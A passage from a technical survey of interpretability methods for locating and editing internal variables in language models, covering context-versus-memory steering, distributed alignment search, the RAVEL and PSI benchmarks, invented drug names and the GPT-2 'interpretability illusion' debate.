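Steering gave mixed results on the base model, which has had no training in following instructions. With ten worked examples in the prompt, steering beat both the written instruction and the steered fine-tuned model. With no examples it scored 0%, presumably because choosing between two answers doesn't help a model that doesn't reliably answer questions. Steering also did little on a base model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the task. They suspect that its weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found the direction, but they didn't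 test this.

The researchers learned separate new directions for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Both directions again worked in related models without fine-tuning. The settings were −5 for context and 5 for memory in Mistral, but 150 for context and −100 for memory in Gemma. The sign is arbitrary and the size depends on the scale of the model's states, so a user has to find both the direction and its settings again for each model family.

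A direction probably survives a change of model because fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use something it already has. Gupta and Gupta (2026) tested this idea in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They computed their own direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small instruct model from Alibaba, by taking its average state on questions where it followed the context and subtracting its average state on questions where it followed its memory. They then trained the model to follow contexts with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and estimated the direction again at five points during training. Its cosine similarity to the original (1 means the same direction) never fell below 0.968, while the share of clear cases in which the model followed the context rose from 58% to 96%.

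### Does the model use this direction by itself?

Transfer shows that the direction can affect the answer in models without fine-tuning, but not that these models use it when nobody is editing them. To test this, Minder and colleagues measured the value along r in unedited runs with written instructions. Models whose values differed more between the two instructions had higher pair accuracy. The correlation was 0.908 across versions of Llama and above 0.87 for the other two families. One would expect this if the models set the value themselves, although a model that handles the instructions well might separate them along many directions.

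A stronger test would leave the instruction in place, remove the direction, and see whether the model can still obey. Gupta and Gupta came close to this when they took the model they had trained with DPO and subtracted the direction estimated before training. The model then followed only the context in 43% of its answers, compared with 70% when they subtracted a random direction of the same size. But 41% of outputs didn't clearly give either the context's answer or the one from memory, compared with 27% for the random direction. So only about half of the lost context answers became answers from memory, and the rest look more like damage to the model.

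Minder and colleagues don't report a comparison with random directions. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), which also uses DAS, is stricter and counts only the margin by which a learned subspace beats random subspaces and a baseline for leaked information. Random directions are unlikely to reach a pair accuracy of 83%, so the missing comparison leaves less doubt about whether the edit works than about how much of its effect reflects the model's own computation. DAS also selects a direction for its effect on the output, so the edit can have a larger effect than the variable normally does.

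### What else changes

Pair accuracy catches one kind of side effect, because an edit that garbles the answer counts as a failure. But all the tests use short factual or arithmetic questions and prompts that ask for one word. Minder and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the direction affects other behaviour, such as following instructions.

Later studies have checked this for related directions. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a direction from the difference between a model's average state on a question alone and on the same question after a false passage. They then steered Llama on questions it had answered correctly, with no false passage present. When steered towards memory, the model lost between 2% and 19% of its correct answers, depending on the dataset, although this should have changed nothing because memory was its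 only source. When steered towards the context, it lost between 8% and 15%.

The number of valid outputs also depends on the steering strength. On one of these datasets, it fell from 1,047 without steering to 749 at the chosen strength and 159 at a somewhat higher one. On a standard test of instruction-following, steering Llama towards the context raised the score from 33.6% to 35.0%, a gain about as large as the uncertainty.

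Gupta and Gupta found milder effects at a moderate strength. Their edit helped on 10.2% of questions and hurt on none. Recall without a context and scores on a science test (75.4% to 75.2%) hardly changed. A general knowledge test fell from 42.3% to 40.0%, about one standard error. The effect on context-following was largest at one and a half times this strength, but there the model's next-word probabilities changed by more than the limit they had set for acceptable side effects.

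These results can't settle the question for Minder's direction, because neither group reports how close its own direction is to Minder's, and they found them in different ways. Minder and colleagues kept the context and changed the instruction, whereas Lou and colleagues changed whether there was a context. Gupta and Gupta estimated one direction for the presence of a context and another for following it, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.15. In three of four tests, steering along one of them still worked after the other had been removed. More than one direction can therefore shift a model between context and memory, so it is probably too strong to call any one of them "the" direction.

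### New questions and more than two options

Minder and colleagues also tested steering on other datasets, where it did about as well as the written instruction or better. One dataset required an extra step of reasoning, and another used arithmetic with false premises. For example, if the context says that 5 = 9, then (5 + 1)/2 is 5 instead of 3. Both fine-tuning and steering worked better when the model could copy its answer from the context than when it had to calculate the answer from it.

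Lou and colleagues used this method as a baseline in a harder setting, where the passages replace the true answer with a false one and the model writes free-form outputs of up to 200 tokens. They counted an output as a success only if it contained the intended answer and not the other. The table shows the success rate for steering towards each source.

| Model | Memory: no steering | Memory: Minder and colleagues | Memory: Lou and colleagues | Context: no steering | Context: Minder and colleagues | Context: Lou and colleagues |
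|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5% | 50.8% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 46.1% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% | 58.6% | 80.9% | 52.6% | 60.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% | 52.1% | 59.0% | 45.8% | 54.6% | 60.2% |

Pair accuracy requires the model to be right under both settings, so it can't exceed accuracy under the worse one. For Minder's method on Llama, that limits it to at most 52.3% here, well below the 73% on the original task. Some of the gap comes from stricter scoring, which counts an output that mentions both answers as a failure. Even so, the direction makes the intended answer more likely in this setting but doesn't reliably determine it.

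Lou and colleagues' direction did better for every model in the table, although they were comparing their own method with a rival's. They found it by subtracting one average from another, without a high-level model or learned swaps. If that is enough, the alignment method may have been just one of several ways to find a direction that controls which source the model trusts.

*Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025) examines cases in which context and memory agree, or each supplies part of the answer. Along a single direction of Minder's kind, the values for these cases centred near zero and overlapped with those for conflicts. This is expected if each value records the balance between the two sources, because it then can't distinguish strong reliance on both from weak reliance on both. The result counts against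 the direction as a general account of how models combine sources, but not against using it to settle a conflict.

Islam and colleagues therefore learned two directions, one for each source. In 83% to 96% of cases, setting both values by hand produced the same answer that the model gave with a written instruction. Among 450 responses based on supplied documents, this kind of steering reduced the number with made-up content from 243 to 193, as judged by a larger Llama model.

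A written instruction is the obvious alternative to these edits. It worked better than steering in Minder's fine-tuned model (95% against 83%) but much worse than steering in the instruct model without fine-tuning. Gupta and Gupta tried a prompt that presents the passage as someone's opinion and asks for the answer according to that person. Their model followed the context on 47% of questions without help, 56% with this prompt, 57% with steering and 76% after DPO training.

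## Facts about cities and multiple-choice answers: changing one variable and naming its new value

The choice between context and memory has only two values, so two stored numbers are enough to set it. Facts about the world are harder to edit. When a language model processes "Paris", it builds an internal state that is used to answer questions about the city's country, continent, language and time zone, so an edit meant for one of these can easily alter the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests whether an edit can change a city's country inside a model while keeping its language or continent the same.

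### Changing one fact and leaving the rest

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each. Suppose a researcher thinks some subspace holds a city's continent. The base input is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". Copying the subspace's value from the last token of "Tokyo" to the last token of "Paris" should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap on the base input "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

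Each of these requirements has its own score:

- The cause score is the share of swaps after which a question about the target attribute gets the source's value.
- The isolation score is the share of swaps after which a question about some other attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over the other attributes.

The overall score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. An edit that does nothing scores near 0% on cause and near 100% on isolation, so it gets about 50% overall. A useful method has to score higher than that.

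Ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS) trains only for a high cause score, so nothing stops it from picking a subspace that carries most of what the model knows about the city. Huang and colleagues' multi-task version adds a second kind of loss. For a target attribute A and n other attributes, it minimises

L = L_cause(A) + (1/n) · (sum of L_iso over the other attributes).

Both kinds of loss have the form −log p(y\*), as in ordinary DAS. In L_cause, y\* is the source's value of A. In L_iso, the question is about a different attribute, and y\* is the base's value for that attribute.

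They tested both versions on Llama 2 7B, a model that Meta released in 2023. These are the results for cities that weren't in the training data:

| Attribute | DAS: cause | DAS: isolation | Multi-task DAS: cause | Multi-task DAS: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86% | 67% | 69% | 92% |
| Country | 84% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| Language | 74% | 36% | 52% | 86% |
| Average of all six | 73% | 51% | 57% | 90% |

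Ordinary DAS changed the country in 84% of cases, but questions about other attributes kept their answers only 30% of the time. A high cause score alone therefore doesn't show that the method has isolated the country. The multi-task version is much more selective, though it also changes the target less often.

Across all five types of entity, the multi-task version of DAS scored 60% on new entities and 66% on new prompt wordings, while ordinary DAS scored 57% on both. Two other methods did no better than leaving the state unchanged. Copying the whole state scored about 40%, and sparse autoencoders, which re-express a state as a long list of features with only a few active at a time, scored 47% to 49%.

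Every supervised method had trouble separating some pairs of attributes, especially country and language. The methods may have missed the right subspace, or the model may work out the language from the country at a later layer. In the second case, changing a city's country to Japan should also change its language, and RAVEL counts this correct consequence as an error. The benchmark treats the attributes as independent, although a city's country determines its continent. Yet the multi-task edits could largely separate country from continent. After an edit changes a city's country to Japan, the model often still places the city in Europe, which suggests that by the middle layers it no longer derives the continent from the country.

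### Searching for the place automatically

Huang and colleagues always edited the model's state at the last token of the entity's name. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose where to edit. It takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's states on both inputs, then picks the token to copy from, the token to copy to, and the subspace. On Llama 3 8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7% on RAVEL, against 76.0% for multi-task DAS, but training took about 2.4 times as much computation.

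A search this flexible can also score well without finding a subspace that isolates the target attribute. The second network could check whether the base input asks about that attribute and, only if it does, choose a location where the edit affects the output. The isolation score would then be good even if the subspace carried every attribute. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid the relevant words from the second network.

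For cities, HyperDAS usually copied from the last token of the source's name to the second-to-last token of the base's. If it had found where the model stores the country, one would expect it to read and write in the same place. Requiring it to do so made little difference for cities (82% before, 84% after) but lowered the score for verbs from 96% to 63%. When one network had to handle all five types of entity, the requirement reduced its score from 81% to 55%. Some of HyperDAS's advantage therefore seems to come from finding edits that work, not from finding where the model stores an attribute.

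RAVEL is now part of *MIB*, a benchmark from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025). One of its two tracks compares methods for localizing causal variables, using fixed pairs of inputs and a hidden test set. In the original comparison, DAS did best, and the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. The only team to enter the causal-variable track improved the scores with low-dimensional and non-linear maps, but a sufficiently flexible map can make the test too easy to pass.

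### Listing the answers instead of writing the algorithm

All these methods take their training targets from a high-level model that the researcher writes in advance. For multiple-choice questions, this model is a program that finds the correct option, records its position and outputs the label at that position. Paolo Muratore and Mackenzie Mathis point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (November 2026) that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends on the high-level model's output and not on its inner workings, so two algorithms that give the same answers after every tested swap will get the same score.

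To use their method, PSI, a researcher therefore needs to supply only a list of possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and a transport rule for how the answer should change after a swap.

In one of their examples, the model is told that coconuts are brown and asked what colour they are. The options are four colours labelled X, C, P and A, with brown second. The variable is the position of the correct option, so the list is X, C, P, A, in that order. The researcher doesn't have to mark C as correct.

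The numbers come from the model. Suppose it gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other labels 0.05. The captured probability, or mass, is the total for the list:

Z = 0.70 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.85.

The other 0.15 is on words that aren't in the list. Dividing each label's probability by the mass gives the reading (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), which shows how the model splits its probability among the listed answers.

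The simplest transport rule is that the base should take on the source's reading. Suppose the source question has labels K, B, Q and D, and its fourth option is correct. If the swap moves the position, the answer to the coconut question should change from C to A, the label of its own fourth option. An answer of D would mean that the swap had copied the letter instead. RAVEL needs a conditional rule, in which the base takes the source's reading if the base asks about the target attribute and otherwise keeps its own.

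To learn the subspace, PSI pairs prompts at random, swaps the subspace, and compares the result with the target reading τ. If the edited model gives answer i the probability pᵢ, the loss for a pair is

−Σ τᵢ log pᵢ = H(τ) + KL(τ‖q) − log Z,

where q and Z are the reading and mass after the edit. H(τ), the entropy of the target, doesn't depend on the edit. The KL divergence measures how far the edited reading is from the target, and −log Z penalises probability outside the list.

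The last term guards against cases where an edited model has an almost perfect reading but will probably say something outside the list, such as when it gives the wanted answer a probability of 0.10 and the rest of the list 0.01. But at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, including the term lowered the IIA for the position from 90.8% to 89.0%, so Muratore and Mathis dropped it for most tasks.

### Results on the benchmark

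The table gives the IIA at the best layer for four kinds of swap. The random subspace is the same size as the learned ones, and its IIA is the baseline for an edit with almost no effect.

| Variable | Model | Random subspace | Whole state | DAS | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, colour questions | Gemma 2 2B | 33% | 77% | 93% | 92% |
| Position, colour questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 68% | 91% | 91% |
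| Position, science questions | Gemma 2 2B | 33% | 74% | 88% | 89% |
| Position, science questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 72% | 84% | 92% |
| City's continent | Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 62% | 85% | 80% |
| City's country | Gemma 2 2B | 51% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| City's language | Gemma 2 2B | 55% | 56% | 70% | 64% |

PSI matches or beats the published DAS scores on most of the multiple-choice variables, but it also had more training. When Muratore and Mathis gave DAS the same number of updates at one layer of Gemma, DAS scored 91.7%, and versions of PSI scored between 89.0% and 92.0%. PSI's main advantage is that it needs neither a hand-written algorithm nor a set of chosen pairs. It can use any prompt as a source, and the variety of sources seems to matter more than careful pairing.

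PSI does worse than DAS on all three city attributes in both Llama and Gemma, probably because its targets are only as clear as the model's own readings. In the reading for a city's continent, the top answer was correct on only 44% of prompts. Country is difficult for both methods, and even DAS scores only 16 points above the random subspace.

Scores for the position variable also depend on the kind of pair, which the averages don't show. In some pairs only the position changes, so copying the letter gives the same answer as copying the position, and PSI and DAS both scored 100%. In others only the labels change, so an edit with no effect counts as correct, which accounts for the random subspace's 33%. Pairs in which both change are the informative ones. PSI scored 79% on these and DAS 86% with equal training, but the benchmark has only 37 of them.

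Muratore and Mathis then changed the labels without retraining. With lowercase letters in both prompts, every learned subspace scored 100%. When the source had digits as labels and the base had its original letters, the model's answer to the base prompt matched the source's position on 92% to 96% of pairs. When the base had digits, it matched on only 45% to 49%, compared with 32% without an edit. Gemma answers 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly, so it must compute those answers partly by some other mechanism. The subspace therefore gives reliable control over the model when the base prompt uses letters, but not when it uses digits.

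### Questions with the correct answers withheld

PSI takes its targets from the model, so it can also learn from questions that the model gets wrong. To test this, Muratore and Mathis used 2,241 four-option school science questions. Gemma answers about 80% of them correctly. They trained subspaces on four targets, only one of which used the correct answers, and checked whether the base run then gave the answer Gemma had given to the source question.

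| Training target | Same answer as the source run, 589 pairs | The same, for the 111 pairs where Gemma got the source question wrong | Official benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's full reading (PSI) | 94.8% | 85.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemma's top answer and its probability, the rest spread evenly | 95.2% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemma's top answer alone | 92.9% | 79.3% | 68.3% |
| The correct answer | 92.4% | 72.1% | 71.5% |

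The differences are largest on questions Gemma gets wrong. If Gemma wrongly chooses the third option, a faithful swap should carry that mistake into the base run. Training on the correct answer instead pushes the subspace to produce something that isn't in the source's state. The official score doesn't measure this because it uses only questions Gemma gets right, and on those the subspace trained on correct answers scored slightly higher.

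Most of the benefit comes from recording Gemma's confidence. Even on questions Gemma answers correctly, its top answer gets on average only 78% of the probability within the list, so a target of 100% doesn't match what Gemma computed.

### Requesting an answer without a source

PSI can also set the variable without a source input. The researcher has fixed what each entry in the list means, and can therefore write down a wanted reading directly. A learned matrix G converts the request into an edit:

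edit = G · [ℓ(wanted reading) − ℓ(current reading)], with ℓᵢ(p) = log(pᵢ/p_k).

Here p_k is the last entry in the list, so a list of four answers gives three numbers. For the coconut question, the current reading gives ℓ = (0, 2.64, 0). To make the model favour the fourth option as strongly as it now favours the second, we set the wanted reading to (0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.82), which gives ℓ = (−2.64, −2.64, −2.64). The difference is (−2.64, −5.28, −2.64), and G turns these three numbers into movements along the 16 directions of the subspace. If the model already has the wanted reading, the edit is zero. A cap on the edit's length keeps it within the range of ordinary differences between prompts.

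Muratore and Mathis train G and the subspace together by adding a second loss that measures how well the edits produce the requested readings. Half of these readings come from other prompts, and the other half are random splits of probability among the answers.

On new prompts, Gemma gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time (by coincidence, the same figure as in the science test). The same kind of controller reached 81.7% in a DAS subspace, 83.9% in a subspace of the 16 directions along which the states vary most, and 34.2% in random directions. So at this layer, the DAS subspace, which had passed the swap test, gave no better control than one the researchers had found without reference to the variable. At another site, for the carry in an addition, requests succeeded 64% of the time, with chance at 50%.

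A request can also be for a mixture, such as an even split between two answers. The amount of probability that would have to move to match the wanted reading was 0.10 for PSI, 0.18 for a swap from the prompt with the closest reading, and 0.44 with no edit.

Training the subspace for both purposes, rather than for swaps alone, lowered swap accuracy by 1.9 points and raised the success rate on requests by 7.9 points. Even with up to eight times as many passes through the data, a subspace trained only on swaps stayed at about 90% on requests, while the jointly trained one reached 97.5%. This comparison considers only the listed answers, which makes it slightly more lenient. The best subspace for swaps is apparently close to the best one for control, but not identical to it.

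The researchers also measured how much each edit disturbed the probabilities of words outside the list, and found a trade-off between success and keeping this disturbance low. They tested only short answers, so the effect on longer outputs is unknown. Making a model say "A" doesn't require an internal edit, so the experiment matters mainly because it showed that a researcher could name a variable's new value in this case.

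### Invented drugs

Such control might be useful with drug names. Many have standard endings, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics, and Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *What's in a Name?* that language models often treat invented names with these endings as real medicines. For example, they asked models what "dimicillin" is and offered a definition that fits the ending, two unrelated definitions, and "non-existent drug" as answers.

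They then used DAS on OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to look for a single direction that determines whether the model accepts such a name. The base and source were invented names with the same ending, one that the model accepted and one that it rejected. As in PSI, the target was the model's own distribution over the options on the source input. Swaps at the last token of the name worked best in layers 7 to 10, where they changed the top answer in about 45% of cases, and had little effect after layer 17.

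Steering was more effective than the swaps. The researchers tested it on held-out invented names by adding or subtracting five times the learned direction at layer 8. This switched the answer to "non-existent drug" for 84% of the names the model had clearly accepted, and to the definition for 76% of those it had clearly rejected. Steering at layer 10 had similar effects. Steering may have worked better partly because a swap moves the state only as far as the source's value, whereas a chosen multiple of the direction can move it further.

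Neither a direction learned at layer 23 nor a random direction at layer 8 changed the answers much. In this case, the swap test did indicate where steering would work. The model probably finishes using the name's token well before layer 23. When Mo and colleagues copied whole states, the effect of the ending was strongest at the name in the early layers and at the final token in the later ones.

They also tried the difference between the model's average states on accepted and rejected names. At layer 8 this changed only 30% of answers, while the learned direction changed 76%. But for context and memory, Lou and colleagues had more success with a difference of averages than with a learned direction, so neither approach is always better.

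Using this direction to make a medical assistant less likely to accept unfamiliar names could also make it reject some real drugs. For 120 of the 653 real drugs in the study, OLMo chose the right definition mainly because of the name's ending, and the edit would weaken that reliance on endings. The steering tests didn't check for this problem because they all used invented drugs.

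## Completing a sentence with the right name: an edit that works through an unused pathway

Steering along the drug-name direction changed OLMo's answers, but that doesn't show whether OLMo relies on this direction when nobody is editing it. Researchers can rarely check, because they don't know how the model does the task. They know more about how GPT-2 small does a simple task called indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model nearly always prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word.

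Kevin Wang and co-workers had already traced how GPT-2 completes these sentences. It mainly uses attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 put a signal at the last token that means roughly "ignore the first name" or "ignore the second name", depending on which name the sentence repeats. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, then attend to the other name and copy it.

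The signal has only two main values, so a single direction could carry it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for that direction. Their base and source sentences contain the same two names in opposite order. If the base starts with "Mary and John" and the source with "John and Mary", and John is the giver in both, the source's signal is "ignore the first name". The first name in the base is Mary, so successfully copying this signal into the base should make GPT-2 answer "John" instead of the correct "Mary".

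They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the inside of that layer's MLP, both at the last token. The residual stream is the running state of 768 numbers to which every part of the network adds its output. The MLP is the part of the layer that works on each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function to each, and uses a matrix W to turn the result back into 768 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream. Wang and co-workers had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task, so a direction inside it that seemed to carry the signal would be suspicious.

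### Two directions mixed into one

As before, a swap along a direction r of length 1 adds [r · (h_s − h_b)] r to the base's state. This can change the answer only if the base and source states differ along r, and if moving along r affects the output. It is tempting to conclude that r carries a variable the network uses. But as Makelov and colleagues point out, r can get these two properties from two different directions. Suppose that

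r = (a + b)/√2,

where a and b have length 1 and are at right angles. The state varies along a from one input to another, but nothing later in the network responds to a. They call such a direction causally disconnected. Moving along b would affect the output, but the state has the same value along b on every normal input. They call this direction dormant. The edit then adds

½ [a · (h_s − h_b)] (a + b).

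The part of the edit along a does nothing, while the part along b changes the output by an amount that depends on a. Swapping along a alone would have no effect, and neither would swapping along b alone, because the base already has the value that would be copied.

Their smallest example has one input, x, and three hidden neurons. The hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron varies but has no effect on the output. The second would affect it but is always 0. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swaps give these results:

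| Direction swapped | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second mixed, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Intervening on either the mixture or the third neuron replaces the base's number with the source's for any pair of inputs, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would be 100% for both. Yet Makelov and colleagues regard only the third neuron as the place where the network carries x, because intervening on the mixture works by giving the second neuron a value it never otherwise has.

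### The two directions in GPT-2

The MLP has plenty of room for such mixtures because W turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state have no effect on W's output. These dimensions form the null space of W, and every direction in it is causally disconnected. Makelov and colleagues split their learned direction into a part in the null space and a remainder, and swapped along each separately.

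Their main measure uses logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" shows how strongly GPT-2 prefers the right name, and they report how much an edit lowers it:

fall = 1 − (logit difference after the edit) ÷ (logit difference before it).

A fall of 100% leaves the names equally likely, and a larger one favours the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Share of swaps that produced the repeated name |
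|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole hidden state | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: learned direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: null-space part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying everything in the MLP slightly increases GPT-2's preference for the right answer, while copying one direction out of 3,072 removes almost half of that preference. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. Removing the null-space part of the direction eliminates most of the effect, even though that part does nothing by itself, as expected from a mixture of a disconnected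 direction and a nearly dormant one.

The problem persisted with a larger subspace. With 100 directions in the MLP, the fall was 62%, but only 17% when the researchers separated the null-space parts from the rest before swapping.

The effect doesn't depend on what the MLP has learned. Makelov and colleagues learned a direction in the hidden state of an MLP with random weights, then added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference more than the original direction had. The position signal reaches the MLP through the residual stream, so some direction in the null space will usually vary with it. W can produce any change in the residual stream, including the one that redirects the name movers. The researchers therefore expect to find such a direction in any MLP between two communicating parts of a network, whether or not the MLP has a role in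 the task.

The researchers accept the direction in the residual stream because several other findings support it. Everything that earlier layers contribute at the last token passes through this state, so no signal there can bypass the edit. The heads that Wang and co-workers had identified write to this direction. It is also close to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, which the researchers computed without DAS. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is good evidence that GPT-2 uses the variable even without the edit. The edit also controls the behaviour fairly well, producing the wrong name in three cases out of four, though this has no use outside an experiment.

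### Changing a fact where the model doesn't store it

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they learned a direction in an MLP to swap so that the model would give the second fact's answer when asked about the first. The swaps often succeeded, but they stopped working without the direction's null-space part. Copying the MLP's whole hidden state had a negligible effect.

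This bears on a popular way to edit facts permanently. ROME, a method by Kevin Meng and co-workers, adds a rank-one matrix to W in a chosen MLP:

W_new = W + p qᵀ.

For a hidden state h, this adds (q · h)p to the output. A swap along r with a fixed source adds (r · h_s − r · h)Wr. Both edits add a multiple of a fixed vector, and the multiple depends only on the component of h along a single direction. The main obstacle to matching them exactly is that r must have length 1, which limits the size of the change.

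Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 once they dropped this limit and set the source's value to zero. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. Without the null-space part, every score was below 0.001. Conversely, they proved that for a single token, each swap has a rank-one weight edit that changes the MLP's output there in the same way. Applying this edit at every token, as a permanent change to W does, made little difference to the model's predictions.

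Peter Hase and co-workers had found that ROME could change facts even in layers where the model didn't seem to store them. A dormant pathway explains this, because the edit requires a direction that varies with the subject and a way to push the output towards the new answer, and an MLP can have both without storing the fact.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a problem for someone who only wants the new answer, because an edit is supposed to change the model. The edit's success doesn't show that the fact was stored where the edit was made. But they judged success mainly by the new answer's probability, and other researchers have found that changing one fact often fails to change others that follow from it.

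### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

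Their central objection is that good explanations also use the null space. They applied the null-space test to the third neuron, the direction everyone accepts in the small example. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the full direction, the swap formula changes the output from 1 to 5. With only the remainder, it changes the output from 1 to 1.8. That is 20% of the full effect, so by this standard the third neuron is an illusion too.

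This calculation leaves the remainder shorter than 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues swap along the whole line it lies on, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. Rescaling gives a hidden state of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third neuron keeps its full effect, contrary to Wu and colleagues' statement that rescaling would make it look even worse. But the mixture also keeps its full effect with rescaling, so the test can't tell the two directions apart in this network. Without rescaling, the mixture keeps 40%, twice as much as the third neuron. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where removing the null space leaves 768 dimensions.

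Wu and colleagues are right about the more general point that a network's states vary in whatever directions its earlier layers produce, and there is no reason to expect those directions to avoid the null space of the next step. When the addition network held S and z as u and v, for example, a correct swap of S needed both u and v, although v lies in the null space. The part that affects the output, u, varies in normal use, whereas the useful part of the MLP direction barely does. Dormancy is therefore a better reason for suspicion than use of the null space.

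But which parts of the network count as dormant depends on the coordinates used to describe it. Wu and colleagues show that one can rewrite the small network so that it computes x − x + x, with the mixture supplying the first x. In this form, the mixture was already active, but another direction cancelled its effect. Removing either the mixture or the third neuron from an unedited run gives an output of 0, so this experiment can't distinguish between them either.

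Makelov and colleagues anticipated this problem and admit that they have no definition of a true explanation to compare an illusory one with. For GPT-2, they argue that exact cancellation in one MLP after another would be a remarkable coincidence, and that the result with random weights suggests the direction is a by-product of linear algebra. They also treat attention heads and MLPs as natural units because the two tend to do different jobs. They concede that it is much harder to call the MLP direction illusory without that assumption.

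Wu and colleagues also question whether DAS found anything in the MLP. An IIA of 4.2% is a failure by the usual standard, given that GPT-2 gets about 92% of the sentences right and Alpaca's boundary variables scored far higher. A large percentage fall in the logit difference can also leave the model's answer unchanged. For example, if the two names share all the probability and an edit lowers the right name's share from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the right name is still the more likely one.

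Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, noting that four heads write the signal and at least three read it, so one component seldom changes the answer alone. That is a fair defence of their measure, but the MLP direction is still not an example of a high IIA with a false explanation. On an average sentence, "Mary" is about 33 times as likely as "John" before the edit, and would still be about six times as likely after a 46.7% fall in the logit difference.

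The swaps between facts did change the answers, but Wu and colleagues object to how the directions were trained. Each direction came from a single pair of facts, and the high-level model behind it just returns the source's answer. They would train DAS on many examples and test it on others, and they doubt that these directions would work for any other facts. Makelov and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they trained DAS on sentences with only two names. It did much better on those sentences than on new ones.

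The two groups agree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues searched for the name-position signal themselves, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They traced the signal to the layer's attention heads, whose combined output scored about 48%, although no single head scored above 0%.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what the explanation is taken to mean. Swaps along the MLP direction do push GPT-2 towards the other name, but the whole-state swap and the random weights are strong evidence against the further claim that GPT-2 normally sends the position signal through this MLP. To find variables that a network really uses, Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream and checking the result with evidence other than the final output. Searching in the residual stream is not always enough, because an edit can also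 build a false variable from directions that are all normally active, as happens with two-digit addition.

### States that no input produces

Even the accepted swap puts the small network in the state (1, 0, 5), although all its states normally have the form (x, 0, x). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such states divergent in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* and ask when they matter.

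Edited states that fall outside a network's normal range are hard to avoid. Suppose that the normal states fill a disc of radius 1, with one state at the right edge, (1, 0), and another at the top, (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of the right-hand state with the second coordinate of the top one gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes that prevent this are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. They also found that edited states, as a group, were further from the natural states than a comparison set of natural states was. This happened in Llama 3 when they added the difference between two averages or rebuilt states with a sparse autoencoder, and in Boundless DAS swaps on the price-check task.

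Some divergence is harmless. If the change lies in the null space of everything that follows, the rest of the network computes the same result. An unusual positive value also does no damage if a later layer responds only to whether the value is positive. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter the intermediate steps.

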